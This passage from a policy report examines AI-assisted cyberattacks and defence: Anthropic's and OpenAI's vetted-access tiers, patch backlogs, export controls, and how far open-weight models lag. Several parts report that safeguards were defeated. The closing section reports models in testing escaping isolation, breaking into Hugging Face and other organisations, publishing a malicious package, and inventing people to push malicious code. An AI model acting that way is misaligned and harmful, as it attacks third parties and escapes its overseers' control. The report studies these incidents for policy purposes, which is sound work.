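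Anthropic publishes more about its own search of open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and the November figures come from a public dashboard by Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
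| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| With a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Known patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Fixing flaws is now slower than finding them, because people have to confirm each one, write a patch and check that it breaks nothing else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The true number of patches is probably somewhat higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and many of the reports are recent.

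Companies that own their code can fix flaws much faster. Anthropic's business customers fixed more than 2,100 in three weeks using a weaker model that was already on general sale. Restricted access to the best model may therefore matter less than having staff who can fix the flaws any good model finds.

The dashboard's public list includes a high-severity flaw in open62541, software that industrial equipment uses to exchange data. Even after the software's maintainers release a patch, a power company with open62541 inside a controller may have to wait for the controller's manufacturer to issue an update.

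Outside experts have questioned Anthropic's figures. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. He also found only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed record when its dashboard showed 421. Garrity's employer sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check his comparison. He also found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. These suggest that separate searches find some of the same flaws, and a head start for defenders can only deprive attackers of flaws they would otherwise have found.

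The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. AISI's tests support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at attacking networks, but they did not compare how well models search source code for flaws.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power and water companies. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations in total, but it expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools.

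Old systems may limit how much organisations benefit from access to the strongest models. Tews (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Is a Warning* that banks and utilities have run outdated software for decades because finding its flaws used to be expensive. Some of these systems are now so fragile that a repair could cause an outage. If Tews is right, a bank that knew every flaw in its software could still need years to replace the affected systems.

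### How long the lead lasted

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to release a comparable model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later the same month. In AISI's first results, GPT-5.5 completed the simulated corporate attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* concluded that the promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

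Anthropic's lead over OpenAI does not measure how long defenders were ahead of attackers, because OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards and gave a less restricted version only to vetted defenders. A criminal who wanted similar help had to defeat those safeguards, steal a vetted user's account or wait for an open-weight model of similar strength. AISI took six hours to defeat the safeguards, which could therefore have delayed a skilled group only briefly. Less skilled attackers probably had to wait longer. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed the same simulated attack in July, but in only one of ten attempts.

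A competing model also gives defenders another supplier, so a utility that Anthropic turned away in April could apply to OpenAI in May. The two companies' releases are therefore a poor measure of how much time defenders lost.

### Tiers of vetted access

OpenAI admitted far more people than Anthropic did at first. Neowin contrasts OpenAI's plan to serve thousands of developers with the few companies Anthropic selected. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May. In October, Anthropic opened its own three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and moved Glasswing members into the highest.

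| Level | Intended users | What it allows | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: standard GPT-5.5 | Everyone | General work under normal safeguards | No security vetting |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Verified defenders | Analysing malware, confirming flaws, checking patches | Identity and a secure login |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorised attacks on systems under test | Stronger vetting and account controls |
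| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, individual researchers | Investigating intrusions, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Identity and login security, with a decision in about two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations with professional testers | Simulated attacks and exploit writing | Evidence of past work and background checks, with a target of two weeks |
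| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Simulated attacks on those systems | In-depth review with the US government and no target date |

OpenAI illustrates its access levels with a publicly known flaw. The standard model refuses to write a working exploit for it. With trusted access, the model writes one that a defender can use to check whether a patch works. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will try the exploit on a live system. OpenAI trained that version mainly to refuse less, so it is not much better at hacking than ordinary GPT-5.5.

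Every new member adds a defender, but also an account that thieves could steal. Suppose each vetted organisation has a 0.5% chance per year of letting an intruder use its access. The chance of at least one such theft in a year is then 22% with 50 members and 63% with 200. Anthropic tries to reduce this risk by limiting the highest tier to 25 users per organisation and requiring managed devices. It is also phasing out API keys in the lowest tier, where a stolen key currently works for seven days at most. These measures directly address the key thefts that let attackers run long campaigns in 2026.

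### The PHP emergency

Defenders can also lose their lead when news of a flaw gets out before the patch is released. This happened in October 2026 with two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that supports the language, had known about one of the flaws since an outside audit in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, explains that the foundation's security team could not agree on a fix. Each option risked breaking other software, and nobody yet knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. Work stalled until AI companies reviewed the code in August. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's view that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did.

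The developers scheduled the patch for 21 October, but someone leaked the flaws a day early (Poireault, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, 2026). At least one attacker seems to have known sooner. One of Amazon's decoy servers, which record attacks, received an attempt to exploit the flaw on 17 October, and Amazon does not know how that attacker learned of it (Tsai, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). Another company's decoys received a suspicious request about 16 hours before the patch came out (OffSeq, *PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026).

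Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while they installed the update. The security company Dream found 25 compromised servers, some in an environment linked to the US government, and attributed the breaches to what looked like an AI-assisted Chinese campaign. But the damage was smaller than many feared, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no wave of attacks. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted.

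Luck and preparation could both explain the outcome. The exploit works less reliably on a busy server because other visitors' requests disturb the order of events it depends on. Hosting companies also patched quickly for their customers. DreamHost, for example, updated its entire network within about a day. A small utility whose website ran there was protected without doing anything or having access to any AI model.

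Attackers can also learn of a flaw from its patch. In July 2026 they began exploiting a flaw in WordPress, which runs many websites, about 90 minutes after its patch came out (UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026)). A bank with automatic updates might install a patch that quickly, but a power company that has to schedule an outage cannot. WordPress is written in PHP, which mostly runs websites and customer portals. An intruder who breaks into one of these should not be able to reach the breakers if the power company has separated its networks properly.

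Restricting who could use the best models would not have solved PHP's main problem, which was getting a known flaw fixed. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation now wants companies that depend on the language to pay for its security. In August, Anthropic created a $35 million fund to help open-source projects fix flaws. The fund consists of Claude credits, which projects can use to help write patches but not to pay engineers to review them.

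### The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June

Anthropic itself chose who could use Mythos Preview, but in June 2026 the US government restricted who could use the company's models. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic announced the general release of Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos or Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

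On 26 June a second letter let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. The approved American operators had gone without Mythos 5 for two weeks, while foreign operators had gone without both models for at least 18 days.

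Officials acted after an American company reported that researchers had got around the models' safeguards and could make them find unknown flaws and write exploits. If that was correct, there was a good case for a temporary shutdown, because an attacker could collect exploits in a few days and keep them after Anthropic repaired the safeguards. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) also mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The worry was that the group could train a copy on the model's answers.

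Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and said other available models could do the same things. A group of security experts urged the government to reverse its decision. If Anthropic was right, attackers could use another model, and the decision mostly hurt defenders.

Hoefer describes two standards a government could apply in such a case. The first restricts a model only if it gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere. This avoids pointless controls, but officials need detailed, current knowledge of every competing model. Waiting for proof that an ability is new is also risky, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. The second standard restricts any model with a dangerous ability, which is easier to administer but could eventually cover almost every frontier model. For grids and banks, a government using either standard should also count what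 defenders lose while a model is unavailable.

*Sovereign by necessity?* reports that operators in allied countries had no warning of the shutdown and no contractual remedy. A European grid operator that relied on Mythos 5 to sort through newly reported flaws would have had to switch models or return to manual work. The paper describes this dependence as more a growing danger than a present one, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings. The eighteen-day shutdown was too short to show whether it changed the number of attacks. Allied operators now know that Washington can cut off a defensive tool within a day, which gives them a reason to keep a second supplier or run an open-weight model themselves.

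### The encryption precedent

The United States also restricted encryption exports for much of the 1990s, generally allowing American companies to export mass-market software only with weak encryption, such as 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to try them all. The government wanted to keep strong encryption from foreign adversaries, but ordinary customers abroad got weaker protection too, and foreign programmers wrote strong encryption of their own.

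In 1997 the US government let American companies provide stronger encryption for online banking abroad, much as it exempted trusted partners in June 2026. It lifted most of its limits on encryption exports in 2000, but some websites continued to accept the weak encryption designed to comply with them. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force connections to these sites to use the weak encryption, a flaw left by limits that were meant to protect security.

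The comparison with encryption has limits. The case for restricting a model that finds flaws is stronger, because the model also helps attackers, while encryption mainly protects its users. Anthropic can also switch off a model it hosts, whereas nobody could recall encryption software that people had already copied. This makes the control more effective against attackers who depend on the service, but it also makes a mistaken shutdown more harmful, because every defender loses the tool at once.

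The legal basis is weaker than the encryption precedent suggests. Hoefer notes that the encryption disputes of the 1990s settled that the government can control exports of code. But using a model over the internet does not transfer it to the user. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power in June. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has challenged the letter in court.

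### Small utilities, regional banks and foreign operators

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Few small electricity cooperatives can spare staff to lobby, since the same people have to install the patches that result from larger companies' searches for vulnerabilities.

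For such a utility, its suppliers' access probably matters more than its own, because it buys most of its software and usually cannot see or change the code. The same is true of many regional banks. C-Edge, the Indian supplier that ransomware disabled in 2024, served nearly 300 small banks, and a supplier like that could protect all its customers with one patch. A law that gave shared suppliers priority would therefore reach more small institutions than one that gave access to more banks.

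Suppliers cannot fix a utility's own mistakes, though, such as badly connected equipment or a default password left in place. To find these, the utility's own network has to be tested. Most infrastructure operators qualify only for Anthropic's lowest tier, which does not cover simulated attacks. To test its substations, a utility has to qualify for a higher tier or hire a firm that has. Hiring a firm costs money, and the review for a higher tier may take weeks.

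Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a way to help utilities without vetting each one. Security companies build the model into their products, and the customer receives a patch or an alert but cannot give the model instructions, so someone who stole the customer's account could not ask the model for an exploit. This could suit a small operator that can afford the product, although a suggested patch is of little use for a controller that only the manufacturer can update.

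Foreign operators may be denied access because of where they operate, however good their own security is. When Anthropic decides whom to admit, it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the organisation to share its access. The concern is reasonable, since a government could order a bank to hand over its login. For the highest tier, the US government also takes part in reviewing every organisation, so a European company that wants to test its grid with these tools depends on American officials as well as on Anthropic.

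### What a law on access would need

Companies and officials now make most decisions about who can use the strongest models case by case, including the choice of "trusted partners" under the June executive order. A statute could make access more predictable, but it would have to settle several questions that current arrangements leave open.

Limiting access to the strongest models would require published criteria for restricting a model and for admitting users. Hoefer notes that the government already tests frontier models but has no public standard for which results lead to a restriction. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a control category once it has identified the technical features that worry it. A utility would also need to know in advance which security measures it must have to gain access, so it could budget for them.

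Rejected applicants should get reasons and a way to appeal. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, but it also decides the new application. An independent body could hear appeals, using staff with security clearances for cases that involve classified evidence. It would have to work quickly, since a six-month appeal is useless if the head start lasts three months. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually run projects like Glasswing.

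The government would still need the power to act immediately if someone defeated a model's safeguards. A law could allow a suspension that expires after, say, seven days unless officials justify an extension. It could also require developers to keep a list of vetted defenders, by country, so that they can cut off other users without cutting off a power company. In June, Anthropic had to shut out everyone partly because it had no quick way to exempt such defenders.

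Access could be fair even if a small utility used a shared testing service run by its industry association or government while a large bank used the model directly. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access for operators abroad. An allied government could vet its own power companies and banks and be responsible for revoking access from any that are careless, and Washington could agree to give notice before cutting off the rest. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce in a crisis, but it would give foreign operators more time to prepare than they had on 12 June.

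## Do open-weight and foreign models cancel the effect?

Safeguards and vetting work because the developer runs the model and can see who uses it. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model avoids both. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published by the security newsletter Risky Business in June 2026, argued that limiting access to Anthropic's strongest model had become pointless for this reason. But open-weight models have so far been several months behind the restricted ones at hacking, so rules on hosted models can still delay some attackers.

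### What a download removes

A company that hosts a model can train it to refuse harmful requests, screen what users ask, ban accounts, and notice when one group is attacking thirty organisations, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. Only the trained refusals remain when attackers download the weights and run the model themselves, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily.

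Attackers may not need to retrain the model. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3 in August, delaying the release of its weights and citing safety. A researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed no Chinese developer had publicly done this before. Z.ai also said it had added request screening, monitoring and refusal training, but screening and monitoring work only if whoever hosts the model keeps them on. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report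 that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but their result fits what AISI and SaferAI found with earlier open models.

Governments keep some control over the best open models because these models are too large to run on an ordinary computer. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. Many criminals would therefore have to rent servers or pay a company that hosts the model, and a law could require both kinds of company to check customers and ban abusers. Such a law would not stop a criminal who used a foreign host or a stolen cloud account.

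### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their test results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into an exploit, with credit for partial progress such as crashing the program. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the top American models averaged 76.2%. The gap was wider for complete exploits, which let an attacker run any code on the target. K3 produced none, while the leading closed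 models averaged 20 out of 41.

The second test was The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network without defenders.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading closed models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

One success in ten attempts is a weak measure of K3's reliability, because the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But it shows that a downloadable model can complete the whole attack. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. That description fits many small utilities' office networks better than a large bank's.

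The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An attacker who cannot get past the safeguards on an American model might therefore get more help from K3, even though K3 is less capable at hacking. The results are also preliminary. Moonshot's hosting of K3 limited which tests the agencies could run, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone.

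### How far behind are the open models?

Researchers measure the lag by finding the first closed model that matched an open model's score. In July AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as a closed model from February. On the ranges, it matched a closed model from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October the research group Epoch AI used its own index of cyber ability to estimate a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

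The lag in general ability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured it with a broad index of AI performance. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models on public sale when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. By this method, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

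The two figures differ partly because Epoch made its estimate before K3.1 Pro's weights were available. But in May Epoch had also found a general lag of only four months (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*), so hacking ability probably does spread more slowly than general ability. The Decoder suggests that the reason may be distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. American services block many answers about hacking, so a company that copies their output would get plenty of ordinary code but few exploits. If this is right, safeguards on hosted models slow the spread of hacking ability to rival models as well as to customers, and few laws mention this second benefit.

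Estimates of how far open models lag also depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, and concludes that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private testers often run open models through outside hosts, whose technical faults can make the models look worse than they are.

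The cyber lag was about five months in the most recent test. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones. They did about equally well, and neither completed AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from June, when the Commerce Department demanded a licence before any foreigner could use it. By November anyone could download K3.1 Pro, which matched it on these ranges. K3.1 Pro refused no tasks and cost about $42 per successful run (Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*).

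### Removing hacking material from training

K3.1 Pro reached that level even though Moonshot had tried to make it worse at hacking. A developer that publishes weights cannot control what users do later, but it can choose what the model learns. During training, Moonshot noticed that K3.1 Pro was getting steadily better at exploiting flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it published and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

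*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot then compared this version with one trained on everything. Each model received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had three attempts to write an exploit that could run any code.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
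| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The additional training raised the score by 57 points, and filtering reduced that gain by about a sixth. Even this small effect is uncertain, because all four scores match a test of 21 tasks with 7, 19, 17 and 18 solved. If the test was that small, the model solved two fewer tasks with filtering, which could be chance.

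Filtering may have done little because exploiting a program takes many of the same skills as debugging it. K3.1 Pro also started from Kimi K3, so the filter could not remove what K3 had already learned. Filtering from the beginning might have a larger effect, but it might also produce a model that is worse at programming, and an attacker with the weights could try to train the missing skills back in. Moonshot's experiment is better evidence that developers can measure this trade-off than that they have struck a good balance. Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same comparison.

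Moonshot wanted to avoid extending the limits of cyber ability with its open release of K3.1 Pro, not to make the model harmless. It argues that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that defenders need open models, for instance to check old code that rarely gets a security review. Power companies and banks have a lot of this code, and a filter that worked well would make the model less useful to them as well as to attackers.

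### What a few months are worth

The value of the lag depends on how fast an operator fixes its systems. Suppose an operator learns of many exposed systems on the day a powerful closed model appears, and fixes half of those remaining every *T* months. If attackers get an equally good open model after *L* months, the share still exposed by then is 0.5^(*L*/*T*). The figures below are invented, but the six-month lag is close to the estimates for hacking, and the three-month lag is close to Raschka's general estimate.

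| Time to fix half of what remains | Still exposed after 3 months | Still exposed after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13% | 2% |
| 3 months | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 84% | 71% |

The office computers of a well-run bank might belong in the first or second row. Control systems that are updated only during planned outages belong in the third row or lower. The same rule on AI developers could therefore help the bank a lot and the power company very little.

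Only the ratio of *L* to *T* matters in this formula, so doubling the lag has the same effect as halving the repair time. The slow company would need a 24-month lag to reduce its exposure to 25%, which is far longer than any of the estimates. With a six-month lag, fixing half its systems every six months instead of every twelve would reduce its exposure from 71% to 50%. Adding one month to the lag would only reduce it to 67%.

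Without safeguards or access limits on the closed model, attackers could use it from the first day, so *L* would be zero and every system would still be exposed. Open-weight models therefore limit how long these restrictions help, but do not cancel the benefit. The benefit ends sooner against attackers who can defeat the safeguards or steal a vetted account.

In some ways, the formula overstates how well operators are protected. Companies usually fix the easy systems first, so the last quarter may take far longer than the first half. An attacker may also need only one exposed system, and a company with 40 systems still has ten exposed when 25% are unfixed. New flaws also keep appearing, and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

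Open-weight models can also turn a new patch into an attack. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Those users needed Mozilla to deliver the fixes sooner after making them public, and a long lag between closed and open models would not have protected them.

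### States with their own models

China does not have to wait for published weights, because some of the strongest developers outside the United States are Chinese companies. Moonshot may still have the unfiltered K3.1 Pro, and if the Chinese government obtained that version, the filter on the public one would be irrelevant. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in another Asian country. Its summary of the case does not identify the model, so the case is weak evidence about which rule might have helped.

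GTG-1002, a group Anthropic believes is sponsored by China, used Claude in 2025 despite the risk that an American company would detect it, presumably because Claude was better or more convenient than the alternatives. An open model is now only months behind, so the group has less reason to take that risk again. Safeguards could then push the most capable attackers to use open models undetected, and defenders would lose warnings like the one Anthropic sent to the group's targets.

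*Sovereign by necessity?* reports that all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from the United States or China. Russia, Iran and North Korea, the other three states named in the American threat assessment, must therefore use a foreign model if they want one of the best. An open-weight model is convenient because no provider can cut them off, so limits on open weights could slow their use of AI more than China's. But an intruder who plans to stay in a power company's network for years can easily wait six months, and all three states have attackers who managed without AI.

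### Which rules could reach an open model

Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a hosted one, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights after a bad result. AISI and CAISI published their K3 results four days before the deadline for releasing the weights, but they had no power to stop the release. AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro about five weeks after that model's weights were public. A law could require developers to complete outside testing before they release weights. The tests should be run with the model's refusals removed, since an attacker can remove them.

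A government could also require the developer to offer a model only as a hosted service for a fixed period before publishing its weights. In the invented example, extending the lag from 6 months to 12 would cut the faster company's exposure from 25% to 6%, and the slower one's from 71% to 50%. The requirement only works if it covers the best open models. Raschka puts the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, about three months behind K3.1 Pro, so an American law that delayed Ergo alone would have almost no effect on attackers, who could use K3.1 Pro instead. A government can threaten a foreign developer's sales in its market, but once the weights are online it cannot remove every copy.

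Requiring developers to filter their models could reduce the danger before publication without keeping the models from defenders. But K3.1 Pro still scored 81%, so a developer could comply with a filtering rule and still publish a very capable hacking model. A limit on the model's measured ability would be more meaningful. The tests would become outdated, as they do for closed models, and regulators would have to decide how much useful security work to give up.

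The Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure in a November 2026 report, according to The Record. They warned that American companies are adopting these models because the models are cheap and work well, and that removing them later would take years. A ban could protect a power company from hidden faults in a model it installs, but it would not stop an attacker abroad from downloading the same model and using it to break in.

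It could also leave the power company with weaker or more expensive tools. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a task cost $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, both of which always solved it. The difference between Opus 4.5 ($12.50) and DeepSeek V4-Pro ($0.28) was larger. An operator can run an open model on its own computers without sending descriptions of its network to a supplier, and nobody can switch the model off as Washington did with Mythos 5. The Decoder notes that when OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help defend itself.

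A narrower ban would keep more of these benefits. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a July letter from the Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups. The association accepts stricter rules for infrastructure when a company in an adversary's jurisdiction still operates or controls the model, but opposes them when an American organisation runs published weights itself and the foreign developer has no remaining access. A ban drawn this way would let a utility keep a cheap local model but block any service that sends its data to China. Hidden faults in the weights would remain, so the utility would still need to test the model and limit what it can access.

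An agreement with China is the only option here that could bind the developers of the best open models directly. In July President Xi called for international cooperation on AI and promoted a new World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Some technical groundwork exists, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested both Chinese and American models for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, using the kinds of hacking exercises and simulated attacks that Western testers use. Beijing also has its own reason to want models tested before publication, because criminals could use open-weight models against Chinese banks and power companies.

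Distrust is the main obstacle to an agreement between the US and China. The White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned American chips, and American intelligence agencies believe China is already preparing to disrupt US infrastructure. The two governments might still agree to test models before publication and warn each other about dangerous ones, because each could check what the other's companies had published. They could not check what each other's intelligence services did with unpublished models.

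## Can rules prevent attacks that start inside AI companies?

A rule that gets AI companies to contain their models directly prevents attacks that start inside those companies. In 2026, models under test broke into outside systems that nobody had told them to attack. Containing the models would have prevented those break-ins. There was no criminal behind them who could have downloaded another model and tried again, as attackers often can when they lose access to one company's model. The companies also have their own reasons to comply, since they don't want to attack anyone.

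Rules about release come too late to prevent attacks that start while a model is still being developed. The American executive order, for example, offers the government access to a model shortly before trusted partners get it. Developers test the model's hacking ability earlier than that, usually with safeguards switched off to see its full capability. OpenAI now says that safeguards for its strongest models must cover development as well as release, and must protect against unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by people.

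### What the models reached

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hard hacking exercises. The models got onto the internet from an environment meant to isolate them and searched other companies' systems for the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took full control of one. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, so a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not have covered it.

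Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models that users download. Hugging Face was still checking whether customers were affected when it published the disclosure. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first announcement that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

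OpenAI was slow to recognise the problem. One of its teams noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not realise what it meant. The models first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI's security alert came eight days later, and the company took another day to connect the activity to Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it.

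OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest case dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found it. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

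In the most serious case, Claude took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude stole the company's credentials and used them to gain further access.

AISI had a similar incident in its own tests between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented several people to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project, but the volunteer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert and found no resulting harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models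 hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed cases on the same day, and that some of the attempts the two testers found had succeeded.

Meta also said in August that its AI had hacked another company, according to a BBC report cited in *Sovereign by necessity?*. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases, some on websites run by American federal, state and local agencies. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form and bypassed restrictions on data. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and notified each agency. Some of these cases came from ordinary internal use, so a rule that covered only hacking tests would have missed them.

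### How often this happens

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. AISI's rate was one in twelve, but its models had internet access by design and a task that was sometimes badly set up. One agent also left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used, so the runs influenced each other. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often a model would attack outsiders in other work.

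AISI then studied the behaviour in simulations, where another AI model simulated the outside world and nothing real was at risk. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that Astra was told only to complete a hacking exercise. AISI switched off OpenAI's classifiers and tested whether Astra would attack software projects outside the exercise to complete it.

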